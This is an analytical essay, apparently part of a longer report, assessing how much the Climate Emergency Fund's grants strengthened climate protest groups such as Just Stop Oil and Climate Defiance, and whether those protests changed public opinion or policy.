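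Safety is one good reason for the difference. CEF's grantees include Students against EACOP, Ugandan students who have faced repression for opposing the East African Crude Oil Pipeline. The fund named them in its own annual report, but another group in their position might not want its government to know that it receives American money. This reason is weaker for a well-known protest group in Britain or the Netherlands, and most of the foreign money in 2024 went to Europe.

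## How much did the grants add to what protest groups could do?

The Climate Emergency Fund (CEF) probably made a large difference to Just Stop Oil and Climate Defiance, which relied on it for much of their early money. It made a small difference to Extinction Rebellion in Britain, which had held mass protests in central London before the fund existed. For the two newer groups, the grants mainly increased organising capacity. There is less evidence that they increased turnout. Much of the two groups' press attention came from cheap stunts by a few people.

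### Does money make a movement grow?

In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald set out resource mobilisation theory, which holds that movements need organised resources such as money, labour and premises to grow, not just grievances. Plenty of people are unhappy about something at any given time, so unhappiness can't explain why one cause produces a movement and another doesn't. They also noticed that much of a movement's money can come from sympathisers who don't stand to gain personally, and that paid organisers can use it to build an organisation. If they were right, CEF started at a good time, because many people were already worried about the climate in 2019 and a modest sum for organisers might have turned some of that worry into protest.

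The main objection is that donors tend to notice a movement once it is already making news, so its income and its crowds can grow together even if the money achieves nothing. In a 1986 study of foundation grants to the US civil rights movement, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that most of the money arrived after the protests had grown. One of CEF's own grants is a small example. In October 2021, five young activists went on hunger strike outside the White House and paid for it with their credit cards. Woody reported that CEF gave them $20,000, without being asked, after the strike had started.

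To judge what a grant added, we need to know what would have happened without it. A fund's share of a group's income is only a rough guide, since a fund that provides 90% adds little if another donor was ready to give the money. A grant can add a lot even at 10% of income if it arrives before anyone else is willing to give.

### Extinction Rebellion

Police arrested more than 1,000 people during Extinction Rebellion's London protests in April 2019, three months before CEF launched. CEF offered established groups money for salaries and housing stipends (Weston, *Climate activists including Extinction Rebellion to receive £500,000 from US philanthropists*, 2019), but Extinction Rebellion was already paying some of its activists. According to the BBC's *'I gave up a six-figure salary to join Extinction Rebellion'*, they could claim "volunteer living expenses" of up to £400 a week, and claims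 for June, July and August totalled £130,000. That would support 25 people for three months at the full rate, or more if some claimed less.

The group could also raise money without CEF. Burnell and Mortimer report in *Scale of Extinction Rebellion's fundraising effort revealed* that it collected £350,000 around the April protests. The Daily Declaration, an Australian opinion site, gives a total of £1.032 million for the 12 months to July 2019. In late 2019 the group's finance coordinator, Andrew Medhurst, told the BBC that it had raised more than £2.5 million that year.

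CEF contributed more than £320,000 to Extinction Rebellion over six months, according to HuffPost UK's *How Extinction Rebellion Is Funded* in October 2019, although the fund had existed for only three of those months. If all of it went to the British group, it made up about 13% of the group's income for the year. The money was worth roughly $396,000 at the time, nearly half of what CEF spent in 2019.

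Other large donors mattered just as much. Gifts of £5,000 or more totaled £1.2 million between March and September, including £300,000 from the rock band Radiohead. Sir Christopher Hohn, a British billionaire, gave £50,000, and the charity he co-founded apparently gave another £150,000, according to TFN's *Extinction Rebellion on road to becoming millionaires*.

Small donors gave fastest once the October protests had begun. The group's crowdfunding page took £427,000 in six days, more than CEF had given in six months. About £100,000 of this arrived in 12 hours, after police raided a building where protesters had stored equipment and the group emailed supporters for help. Burnell and Mortimer counted more than 8,500 donors, with a median gift of £20. The protests and the police response to them brought in the money, as the objection to resource mobilisation theory would predict.

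CEF may have added somewhat more than 13%, because it also used its money to attract other gifts. In August 2019 Neilson pledged $350,000 if other donors matched it by the end of the month. With a day or so left, the appeal had reached just over £216,000, according to UK Fundraising's *Climate Emergency Fund pledges $350k to Extinction Rebellion, if others match it*. Some of those donors would have given anyway. Even if none would have, and they matched the pledge in full, CEF would account for only about a quarter of Extinction Rebellion's income that year.

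The October protests cost around £1 million. The group spent £200,000 on things like leaflets and coaches from as far away as Scotland, and about £50,000 on three meals a day for 20,000 activists. Such spending can raise turnout by helping people travel further and stay longer. Arrests rose to 1,828. But it is hard to say how many extra people the money brought, because the 20,000 is the group's catering figure, not a crowd count, and the number of arrests depends partly on how the police respond.

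Without CEF, Extinction Rebellion would almost certainly still have held these protests, perhaps with fewer coaches and a smaller press operation. This is the most certain of the three counterfactuals, because the group grew before it received the grants and it published its spending. The fund may have been more useful later. Clare Farrell, a co-founder of the movement, told Woody in 2023 that most of its income came from individuals, but that CEF's grants covered the upfront costs of big protests, which then attracted public support.

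The effect of grants to Extinction Rebellion chapters abroad is harder to judge. CEF says in *Our Grantees are Fighting Fossil Fuels* that the Dutch chapter brought out tens of thousands of people for its 27-day blockade of the A12 in 2023, and that police made more than 9,000 arrests. The fund attributes the chapter's growth to an earlier protest against private jets. If so, that protest did more to bring people in than a grant did, although the grant may have helped pay for the organising behind it. In the US, where Extinction Rebellion was never as big, Fox News found that CEF had earmarked a $206,000 grant for the group in 2022.

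### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil announced its campaign on 14 February 2022 and began blockading oil terminals in April. CEF had already paid for recruitment, training and education, according to the UK Energy Research Centre. In April 2022, Salamon told Gayle that CEF was Just Stop Oil's lead institutional funder and, she thought, its only one. In October, the US radio station Michigan Public (2022) reported that most of the group's operating money came from CEF. The Stanford Social Innovation Review later reported that CEF provided roughly 90% of the group's money in its first year and 50% in its second.

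That 90% is possible, but only under some favourable assumptions. CEF's 2022 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists $3,161,151 in grants to the United Kingdom, 63% of its grants that year, but doesn't name the recipients. Extinction Rebellion had received about $200,000 by April, which leaves at most $2.96 million for Just Stop Oil, or about £2.4 million at that year's average exchange rate. If this was 90% of Just Stop Oil's income, other donors gave a total of about £265,000.

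According to Big Issue's *What's next for Just Stop Oil?*, the British green energy entrepreneur Dale Vince gave the group more than £340,000 in total. LADbible quoted him as saying he had funded it "from its inception" through summer 2023. If he paid evenly over that time, he would have given roughly £200,000 in the first year. CEF would then have had to give at least £1.8 million ($2.3 million) to provide 90% of that year's funding, even if there were no other donors.

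So Just Stop Oil would have needed to receive most of CEF's British money for the year. It may have done, since Fox News also concluded that the group was probably the fund's largest recipient. But some of the money may have gone to the A22 Network. Clark wrote in the Spectator that the network funded Just Stop Oil, but it also had campaigns in other countries to support. It is safe to conclude that CEF provided most of Just Stop Oil's early money, but only the group's accounts could confirm the 90% figure.

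The grants supported a small group that protested very often. Just Stop Oil's organisers said that about 400 people accounted for more than 1,000 arrests in the first month, an average of at least 2.5 each. Salamon was impressed by how much they had done with "not that many activists". Just Stop Oil later counted about 3,300 arrests over its three years, around 30% of them in that first month. The money helped the group launch with a burst of protest, but arrests did not continue at that rate. It isn't clear how many organisers the grants paid for or what they earned.

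Without CEF, a campaign like Just Stop Oil would probably still have started, but it would have been smaller and taken longer to begin. Roger Hallam, one of its founders, had already co-founded Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain, so he and his colleagues knew how to recruit people willing to go to prison. Vince was also ready to pay. But CEF had funded Insulate Britain too, so that campaign doesn't show what these organisers could do without the fund's help. We don't know whether Vince would have given more to fill the gap. If he would have, CEF added less than its share of the income suggests.

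### Climate Defiance

Climate Defiance first made headlines in spring 2023, when members blocked roads near the White House Correspondents' Dinner. The Stanford Social Innovation Review gave the same percentages for this group as for Just Stop Oil, 90% in the first year and 50% in the second. Tax filings allow a better check of the figures for Climate Defiance than of those for Just Stop Oil.

The Washington Free Beacon's *Hollywood Elites Bankrolling Environmentalist Group Disrupting Events Across the US* found that CEF gave $357,500 to the Oil and Gas Action Network, which gave $296,000 to Climate Defiance Action. It found no direct grant to Climate Defiance in CEF's filing for 2023. Climate Defiance Action received $542,056 in contributions and grants that year. If the whole $296,000 came from CEF, the fund provided 55% of that total.

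To reach 90%, CEF would have had to provide another $192,000 by some other route. It may have done so, or "first year" may refer to the group's first few months, when it had hardly any other donors. The share could also be lower than 55%, because the Oil and Gas Action Network collected donations from other people and could have passed some of them on.

The claim about the second year is better supported. CEF gave Climate Defiance's two arms $493,292 in 2024. A later Washington Free Beacon article first described these grants as "nearly all" of the group's funding, then as more than half of the two arms' combined grant revenue. CEF provided all of the charitable arm's revenue.

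The $296,000 would pay about five full-time US organisers for a year, at an illustrative cost of $59,800 each, if the group spent it on nothing else. Climate Defiance interrupted dozens of fundraisers, conferences and other events in 2023. A volunteer could interrupt any one of these by buying a ticket and standing up to shout, but interrupting dozens in a year requires someone to track officials' schedules, find people who are free to attend and publish the video afterwards. Paid staff can do this work much more easily.

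These protests don't require a crowd. Police arrested eight people at the Congressional Baseball Game in June 2024, one of the group's best-known protests. CEF gave its 2024 grants for "basebuilding", so it presumably wanted the group to grow, but protests like these can succeed without growth.

CEF also made it easier for Climate Defiance to receive money in its first two years. *Disruptive climate group lands tax-exempt status* (Bravender, 2025) reports that Climate Defiance's charitable arm could take money directly from foundations and donor-advised funds only after it gained tax-exempt status in 2025. Before that, a cautious foundation would have had to find its own legal way to fund a new group that interrupts senators, while CEF and the Oil and Gas Action Network already had one.

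Climate Defiance raised around $246,000 from others in 2023, so it could probably have existed without CEF on half the budget or less. Its income might have fallen by more than the lost grant, because viral videos attract donations and a group with fewer organisers would have made fewer videos. But a different donor could have given money instead. CEF very likely allowed the group to protest more often, but it's uncertain how much more.

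### More people, more protests or more coverage?

The clearest gain for both of the newer groups was that the same people could protest more often. Organisers handled the planning and training, and volunteers could take part again soon after a protest.

An effect on turnout is harder to find, partly because CEF's totals for all its grantees don't rise and fall with its spending. The fund said its grantees trained more than 15,000 people and mobilised more than 47,000 in 2022. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gives a combined figure of 214,000, more than three times the 2022 total, although its grants fell by 28% that year. In 2025, with slightly larger grants than in 2023, it counted 110,000 people mobilised.

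The unusually high figure for 2023 may come from a few very large events. That September, Dutch activists blockaded the A12 motorway, and the March to End Fossil Fuels took place in New York. CEF says that one of its grantees, New York Communities for Change, played a central role in the march. But many other organisations bring people to an event of that size, so if CEF's total includes everyone who came, part of it reflects those organisations' work.

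Coverage depended more on the type of protest than on its cost. Mel Carrington, a Just Stop Oil spokesperson, told Woody that the group got "no press coverage whatsoever" when it disrupted fossil fuel infrastructure for days, but that one person jumping on a snooker table made the front page. Blockading oil terminals in spring 2022 took hundreds of people and led to many arrests, while the soup protest that October took only a few people. The stunts that got the most coverage cost almost nothing, though a grant can pay for a spokesperson and give a group time to try several ideas.

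CEF's figures for press attention are also questionable. It told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that its grantees had generated more than 170,000 media mentions in total, but on its website it credits the A22 Network alone with more than 300,000 "press hits". The two figures may count different things, such as original articles and reprints. Eubanks valued the coverage at $4 billion in advertising, or more than $300 for every dollar of the $12.8 million in grants. But advertisers control the content of their adverts, whereas much of the coverage of Just Stop Oil was about delayed drivers and damaged paintings, and some of it might have helped oil companies.

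### What money couldn't offset

Paid organisers could recruit and train volunteers, but each volunteer still had to decide whether to risk arrest, and in Britain that risk grew quickly. In 2022 Parliament responded to Extinction Rebellion's mass protests with the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act, which gave police more power to impose conditions on demonstrations. The Public Order Act followed in 2023, with new offences aimed at direct action. *Just Stop Oil stops?* (2025), from the British section of the Association of European Journalists (AEJ UK), lists "locking on" and tunnelling among the activities the new laws targeted. The government also lowered the threshold for police intervention from "serious" to "more than minor" disruption, though the courts later ruled this change unlawful.

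In July 2024 a judge at Southwark Crown Court sentenced Hallam to five years in prison for conspiring to block the M25, the motorway around London. Four other Just Stop Oil supporters received four years each. According to AEJ UK, these were the longest sentences a British court had ever given for nonviolent protest. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced Hallam's sentence to four years, two of the others' to three years and the remaining two to 30 months, but they were still the longest on record.

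Activists could go to prison even if they disrupted nothing. Police stopped Ella Ward and other Just Stop Oil members before they reached the runway at Manchester Airport in August 2024. According to Index on Censorship (2025), Ward spent ten months in jail awaiting sentence and then received 18 months. Others in the group received up to 30 months.

Just Stop Oil told The Guardian's *What next for climate activism* (2025) that it knew of about 180 cases in which courts had remanded its supporters in custody or sent them to prison. That is about one for every 18 arrests. A volunteer who had been arrested several times by 2024 therefore had good reason to worry about the next arrest. CEF's rules prevented it from paying for bail or lawsuits. Even a fund without those rules could only have reduced the financial cost, because volunteers would still have had to serve any prison sentences themselves.

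Lawyers and activists believe this put people off. Nuala Lam, who took part in Extinction Rebellion (XR), told the Guardian that "something like XR would be more difficult now" because people can no longer join at different levels of risk. By August 2026, the human rights organisation Liberty was describing a "chilling effect" from successive laws, including a newer ban on "cumulative disruption" (Mortimer, *Where Are the Climate Protests?*, 2026).

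The laws can't explain everything, however. Extinction Rebellion in Britain announced a pause in its disruptive protests in January 2023, 18 months before the M25 sentences, to build a broader coalition instead. It still exists but no longer organises mass disruption on the scale of 2019. Graeme Hayes, a sociologist at Aston University who has studied these groups for years, told the Guardian that they aren't built to last. Even in the best conditions, their members get tired from constant conflict with the public and the authorities. Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain had followed this pattern before Just Stop Oil did.

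Just Stop Oil gave a more positive reason for stopping. On 27 March 2025 it announced that it would end direct action because its first demand, no new oil and gas, was "now government policy", according to a statement in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025). It held a final march in London on 26 April, where members again called the campaign a success, as Gold Radio's *Direct action group Just Stop Oil holds final protest* (2025) reported. But Labour had come to power with that policy in July 2024, and the group kept planning disruption, including the protest at Manchester Airport the following month. Winning the demand may have made it easier to stop, but it doesn't explain the timing. The arrests and exhaustion probably explain more of it.

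A shortage of money may also have contributed to Just Stop Oil's end. Vince stopped funding the group in autumn 2023, saying that more protests would be "counterproductive", and put his money into a campaign to get people to vote. CEF's grants to Europe, including Britain, fell from about $3.8 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2024. Just Stop Oil continued for about 18 months after Vince left, so losing his money wasn't enough to end it. But its funding probably wasn't steady, so its end isn't a good test of whether a group with steady funding can survive a crackdown.

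Some British activists have since begun acting in secret through groups such as Shut the System. This reduces their risk of arrest, but it would have made them ineligible for funding under CEF's 2022 rule against activists who conceal their identities. CEF has instead backed Assemble UK, a close ally of Just Stop Oil. Assemble UK holds citizens' assemblies to agree on popular demands and turns to nonviolent protest only if the government doesn't respond, so people can join without risking arrest at first.

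## Did the protests it paid for change opinion or policy?

The Climate Emergency Fund (CEF) has good evidence that its grantees attracted press attention, but much less evidence that they changed opinion or policy. In most studies of similar protests, people disliked the protesters, felt slightly warmer towards moderate climate groups and kept roughly the same views on climate policy. CEF or its admirers credit its grantees with four big decisions. Only the end of new North Sea oil and gas licences had largely survived by spring 2026, and the Labour Party had other reasons to adopt that policy.

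### What was the press attention worth?

Salamon told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that CEF's grantees accounted for 5% of all climate coverage. She based this on data from Meltwater, a service that tracks media mentions. In the same article, Eubanks estimated that the coverage was worth $4 billion in advertising, compared with $12.8 million in grants.

Neither figure came with dates, but both seem to cover 2022 to 2024. The fund's tax returns show $12.9 million in grants for those three years. The fund counts more than 230,000 news stories about its grantees from 2022 to 2025, including more than 62,000 in 2025. That leaves about 168,000 for the first three years, close to the 170,000 mentions in the article.

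The $4 billion is an "advertising value equivalency", an estimate of what it would cost to buy the same exposure as adverts. The formula in Meltwater's *PR metrics* multiplies an article's reach by 0.025 and by 0.37. Meltwater defines reach as the number of different people who visit the outlet's website in a month, whether or not they read the article. Craig's *Advertising Value Equivalency (AVE) in Coverage Reports* explains the other two numbers for a rival service that uses the same formula. The 0.025 is the assumed share of visitors who view any given article, and the 0.37 is the assumed value of each visitor in dollars.

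If a newspaper's website has 40 million visitors a month and runs one article about a road blockade, the formula credits the article with a million views and values it at $370,000. A hostile editorial or an article that almost nobody opened would get the same value. If CEF used this formula, its $4 billion figure implies 10.8 billion article views, more than one for every person alive.

The calculation doesn't measure whether readers changed their minds. Meltwater itself calls the method controversial and says it gives an idea of potential, not actual, value. The main trade body for measuring public relations has rejected the method since 2010, according to Mentionlytics' *Advertising value equivalency*.

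The 5% figure is more useful because it doesn't put a price on anything. But it depends on which stories count as climate coverage, and it doesn't show that the protests increased total coverage. An editor with room for one climate story might run the snooker protest instead of a report on floods.

CEF also reports that its disruptive grantees averaged 39 times as many media mentions per protester as its non-disruptive ones. Mentions per protester go up when fewer people attend, so two people throwing soup can score higher than a march of thousands that gets more coverage. The figure therefore doesn't show that each extra protester would bring more coverage.

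The attention also continued after Just Stop Oil, the fund's most famous grantee, stopped protesting in spring 2025. Climate Emergency Fund's *Annual Report 2023* gives 44,000 media mentions for that year, when Just Stop Oil was at its most active. The total for 2025 was about 40% higher. The fund may have changed how it counts, but its coverage doesn't seem to have depended on one group.

The largest rise in public attention began before CEF could have had much effect. Searches for terms such as "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" rose by 2,000% in 2019, with spikes around major acts of civil disobedience, according to an opinion piece in the Big Issue. Extinction Rebellion's protests in April 2019 took place before the fund existed.

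### Do radical protesters help moderate ones?

A protest can change what people think of the protesters, of other groups with the same cause, or of the policy both want. Researchers have measured all three and found that they often change in different directions.

The idea that radicals help moderates comes from the sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect". Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes his study of donations to seven US civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that moderate organisations received more money, much of it from white donors, as radical ones became more prominent. But the civil rights movement may have been gaining ground anyway, which would have encouraged both donors and radicals.

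Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem with two experiments involving 2,772 people in total. In the second, about 1,650 people read about an invented climate group. Half read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins. The other half read that its activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of another invented group, which lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully.

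People who had read about the stone-throwers gave the moderate group an average support score of 73.2 out of 100, compared with 69.3 among the rest. They were also about four points more willing to attend one of its events or sign its petition. These effects are small. The difference in support is about a seventh of a standard deviation, the same size as the effect in an earlier experiment about animal rights groups.

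The researchers think people judged the moderate group by comparison. It seemed less radical next to a group that threw stones, so people identified with it more. The radical group lost support, and people's views on climate policy didn't change measurably. When the radical group differed only in its demands, calling for an end to fossil fuels within a year instead of a gradual phase-out, the moderate group's support stayed about the same.

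This finding may not apply to CEF, for two reasons. First, participants read about the groups one after the other, which, as Simpson and colleagues point out, makes a contrast easy to notice. People who follow the news may hear about a road blockade in March and a moderate charity in June, and many won't distinguish between them. Second, the invented radicals were violent. CEF doesn't fund violence, and milder disruption may produce less contrast or less anger.

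*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found less consistent effects. In two experiments, participants read invented newspaper articles about either a British campaign over sustainable university catering (485 participants) or a US campaign against fracking (455). Adding radicals raised support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second it only lowered support for the radicals.

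### The M25 survey

Social Change Lab, a British research group, tested the idea on a Just Stop Oil blockade. Just Stop Oil had told the researchers in advance that it would block the M25 from 7 to 11 November 2022. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the blockade and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

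In its original write-up, Social Change Lab reported that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The link was weak but unlikely to be due to chance. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with a 0.09-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives an average gain in support of about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale.

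Support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.06 points, so even if the link was causal, Just Stop Oil would explain only about a third of the increase. The Lab also described the change as equivalent to 1.75 million more supporters, but that number includes the whole change between the two surveys. Other events could have contributed to it, such as the COP27 climate summit, which began the day before the blockade.

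The survey also tested support for Just Stop Oil's own demand. The *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* include whether the government should stop granting new oil and gas licences, stop exploration for new fossil fuels and pay for home insulation. Average support for these policies rose from 4.28 to 4.49, but people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil didn't become more supportive than others. The link between increased awareness and increased support was slightly negative, though weak enough to be due to chance. The Lab thought COP27 had probably caused the rise.

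The blockade may have divided people. Those who already felt little connection to Friends of the Earth seemed to become less supportive of climate policy as they heard more about Just Stop Oil, while admirers of Friends of the Earth seemed to become more supportive. This pattern was too weak in the before-and-after data to be reliable.

CEF cites research by Social Change Lab, an organisation it has helped finance. It isn't clear how much the fund gave or whether any of the money paid for this survey. The Lab registered its analysis in advance, published its data and reported the disappointing result on policy. These are good reasons to take the survey seriously, but it would still be useful for researchers with no connection to the fund to repeat it.

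### How backlash and support can coexist

Some studies appear to show that disruption does serious harm. In 2022 Shawn Patterson and Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania asked US adults how nonviolent disruption, such as blocking commuters and attacking artworks, affected their support for efforts to address climate change. Of the respondents, 46% said it decreased their support, 13% said it increased it and 40% said it made no difference.

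This survey asked people how the protests had affected their own support. Someone annoyed by a blocked road may say that it reduced their support for the cause just to express annoyance, even if their views on a carbon tax haven't changed. A better test is to ask people about the policy without asking how protests affected them, either before and after a protest or in groups that have read about different protests.

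Experiments have also found some backlash. In six experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Willer, Matthew Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests made people identify less with causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Willer and Feinberg also worked on the later radical flank experiments, so they have found both effects. In those later experiments, they asked people about a separate, moderate group rather than the movement whose members used the extreme tactics.

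More recent research has mostly found that disruptive climate protests can turn people against the protesters without reducing support for their cause. CECE's *How Effective are Climate Protests at Swaying Policy* (2023) reports that Dana Fisher, Oscar Berglund and Colin Davis concluded in *Nature* that year that disruption didn't seem to reduce concern about climate change or support for climate policy. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two later studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme protests could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no loss of support for the wider movement or for climate action.

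A commuter stuck behind a Just Stop Oil blockade can think worse of the group without changing their mind about oil licences. They learn nothing new about licences from the delay, and most people already have an opinion about climate change. If Friends of the Earth then makes the same case politely on television, it may seem reasonable by comparison.

According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radical groups could either help or harm moderates, and that harm was more likely when the radicals used violence. Moderates could benefit even if people disliked the radicals, but only if people saw the protests as within moral limits.

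In Germany, protesters may have crossed those limits without using violence. A Hamburg team led by Hendrik Meyer found that German media covered Last Generation mainly as a story about crime and extremism, while coverage of the school strikes usually mentioned the strikers' demands. Meyer thinks Last Generation's effects were probably negative, perhaps because blocking cars offends Germans as violence offends people elsewhere. The polling organisation More in Common found that support for the German climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in 2023, although a bitter argument over a home heating law probably contributed.

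Yet concern about the climate itself did not fall. In a 2024 study with 24,535 participants, Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl compared Germans who happened to be surveyed just before climate protests with those surveyed just after. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after the protests, and they found no group in which it fell significantly. The protests included peaceful marches as well as civil disobedience, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of disruption. It still suggests that Germans could turn against the movement while remaining worried about the climate.

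The protests CEF funded therefore probably made public opinion in Britain slightly more favourable to moderate groups, but did little anywhere to change support for the policies its grantees demand. Their effect on opinion in Germany is uncertain.

### Four claimed policy victories

Protesters can also change policy without winning over the public, by putting pressure directly on politicians and companies. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article credits CEF's grantees with helping to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, getting private jets banned from Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport and ending new North Sea licences, though it admits the link is hard to prove. CEF also credits them with the US pause on gas-export approvals.

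**The Inflation Reduction Act** was the largest US climate law to date when President Biden signed it in August 2022, but CEF had little to do with it. Climate Defiance, CEF's best-known US grantee, didn't exist yet, and most of the fund's grants that year went to Britain. The fund had supported the White House hunger strikers in October 2021, but two months later Senator Joe Manchin rejected the bill they wanted passed.

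Manchin, a Democrat from a coal state, had the deciding vote in an evenly divided Senate. He agreed to a smaller bill in July 2022, after negotiators added provisions that protected oil and gas leasing. Activists had more influence earlier, when they helped make climate change a priority for Democratic candidates. But the Sunrise Movement's famous sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office took place in November 2018, eight months before CEF launched. In July 2025, President Trump signed a law that ended the Act's tax credits for electric cars and set early deadlines for its wind and solar credits.

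**Schiphol's plan to ban private jets** fits the timing of a protest much better. In November 2022, hundreds of activists from Extinction Rebellion and Greenpeace targeted private jets at the airport by entering the area where they park, and some sat in front of the planes. Five months later, the airport gave in and announced that it would ban private jets by 2025 or 2026.

But Schiphol was also under pressure over noise. In June 2022, before the protest, the Dutch government had said it would reduce the number of flights for that reason. The airport announced the jet ban together with a ban on night flights, as part of a plan to become quieter and cleaner. Private jets may have been easy to give up, since they carried few passengers. Even if some reduction was coming anyway, the protest could have determined which flights the airport chose to cut first. But Schiphol only announced a plan.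 Private jets were still using the airport in 2025, and there is no sign that the ban has taken effect since.

**The end of new North Sea licences** is the best evidence that protests CEF paid for changed policy, because Labour's pledge became public about a year after Just Stop Oil began demanding it. By then, 87% of people in Social Change Lab's first survey had said they had heard of the group.

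But Labour was already moving in this direction before Just Stop Oil existed. In 2021 it opposed development of the Cambo oil field near Shetland. Denmark had ended new licensing in its part of the North Sea the year before, and in May 2021 the International Energy Agency had published a path to net zero emissions that needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Dale Vince, who helped fund Just Stop Oil, was also a large Labour donor, so he had a more direct way to make the same argument to the party. Keir Starmer, then Labour's leader, publicly condemned the group's tactics.

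The Conservative government did the opposite of what the protesters wanted. It opened a new licensing round in October 2022, six months after the blockades began, and approved the large Rosebank field the following year. The M25 survey also showed no sign that the group was making its demand more popular. If Just Stop Oil influenced Labour, it probably did so by keeping the issue in the news and giving politicians who already agreed a reason to act. This could have made Labour's pledge firmer or brought it forward, but the party might well have made it anyway.

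The policy has mostly lasted. Just Stop Oil (2025) still claimed it as a victory that December, and the Climate Emergency Fund's April 2026 brochure treats it as secure. The brochure overstates one point by crediting grantees with halting North Sea "exploration". Companies kept the licences they already had, and in November 2025 the government said it would allow some new drilling close to existing fields.

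On 26 January 2024, the Biden administration **paused approvals of new liquefied natural gas exports** to most countries while it reviewed their effects. In its latest annual report, the Climate Emergency Fund says that the pause followed "years of disrupting Biden officials" by Climate Defiance, but the group had first made headlines only nine months before the pause.

Climate Defiance did pressure the right people by confronting senior officials in person. But Gulf Coast residents had been fighting export terminals for much longer. Bill McKibben, the activist whose praise for the pause appears in the fund's report, was helping to organise a large February sit-in at the Energy Department. Some US manufacturers also wanted fewer exports because they feared higher gas prices, and Biden needed young voters in an election year. Climate Defiance was one of several groups that may have influenced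 the decision, and nobody has found a good way to measure how much each contributed.

The pause lasted less than a year. A federal judge blocked it in July 2024, and Trump ended it on his first day in office in January 2025. His administration then began approving new exports. The pause delayed some projects but did not affect export terminals that already had approval.

All four examples come from people who started with a policy they liked and looked for a protest that preceded it. A fair test would also count protests that were followed by no change, or by governments doing the opposite. Even with smaller wins, the fund sometimes credits protests too readily. It says that Climate Defiance, by confronting Maryland's governor, forced the state's legislature to override his veto of a climate bill. But the legislators had already passed the bill once and might have overridden the veto anyway.

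### Six tonnes per dollar

CEF says in its brochure that each dollar spent on protest could cut emissions by 6 tonnes of carbon, citing Giving Green, an organisation that recommends climate charities. The estimate comes from *Fighting Climate Change with Progressive Activism in the US* (Stein and Huynh, 2021), which measures emissions in CO2e, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as the gases emitted.

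They modelled two kinds of climate bill, using real bills that Congress was considering in 2021:

1. A progressive bill, passed by Democrats alone, would prevent about 3,200 million tonnes of emissions between 2022 and 2030.
2. Activism would increase the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points. Five percent of 3,200 million is 160 million tonnes.
3. A bipartisan bill would prevent about 160 million tonnes, and activism would increase its chance by one point. Congress would consider 2.5 of these for each progressive bill, which adds about 4 million tonnes.
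4. The activism would cost $24.5 million, the Sunrise Movement's total revenue from 2015 to 2020.

Dividing 164 million tonnes by $24.5 million gives 6.7 tonnes per dollar, or about 15 cents a tonne.

The weakest assumption is the five points in the second step. Stein and Huynh based it on research and interviews, and most of the insiders they spoke to thought the bill's climate provisions wouldn't have existed without activist groups such as Sunrise. That makes some effect plausible but doesn't establish its size, and they call their choice "highly subjective". If the true figure were half a point, a dollar would prevent about 0.8 tonnes of emissions. In their most pessimistic case, which they thought very unlikely, activism makes bipartisan bills less likely to pass, and each dollar adds almost a tonne.

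The progressive bill was also a poor guide to what Congress would do. A single programme to reward power companies for switching to clean electricity accounted for 92% of the bill's emissions cuts. Democrats dropped this programme in October 2021, within weeks of the estimate's publication, because Manchin opposed it. Counting only the remaining 8%, the same calculation gives about 0.7 tonnes per dollar. That is too low as a final estimate, because the Inflation Reduction Act replaced the programme with tax credits that modellers expected to cut emissions substantially. But Congress cut back many of those credits in 2025.

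The model is based on Sunrise, which lobbied Congress and campaigned in elections, so its result may be a poor guide to the effects of blocking roads or interrupting sport. The model also counts only Sunrise's budget as the cost. If the whole climate movement produced the five points, the real cost would be higher. At ten times the cost, the estimate is 0.7 tonnes per dollar. Even if past activism did cut emissions this cheaply on average, an extra dollar today could do less.

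At 6 tonnes per dollar, the $22.5 million that CEF has granted would have prevented 135 million tonnes of emissions, more than a third of the UK's annual total. Nothing in the fund's record supports a claim of that size. Stein and Huynh concluded only that activism could be nearly as cost-effective as the best policy charities. Giving Green has since said, in *Eager to Measure the Impact of Your Climate Donation*, that it is impossible to measure precisely how much its recommended charities cut emissions per dollar.

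The brochure also cites another estimate, that giving to Extinction Rebellion or Sunrise does 6 to 12 times as much good as giving to top-rated climate charities. The fund calls this a study in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. It was written by James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab and had previously worked for Extinction Rebellion. He may be right, but he is close to the movement, and his estimate depends on the same kind of guess about how much protesters changed policy.

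### The 3.5% rule

Many climate activists, including Extinction Rebellion's founders, have taken their strategy from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. With Maria Stephan, Chenoweth studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. This became known as the 3.5% rule.

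In the UK, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people. CEF says its grantees mobilised over 440,000 people across all countries between 2022 and 2025, and this probably counts some people more than once. No grantee has come close to the 3.5% threshold in any large country.

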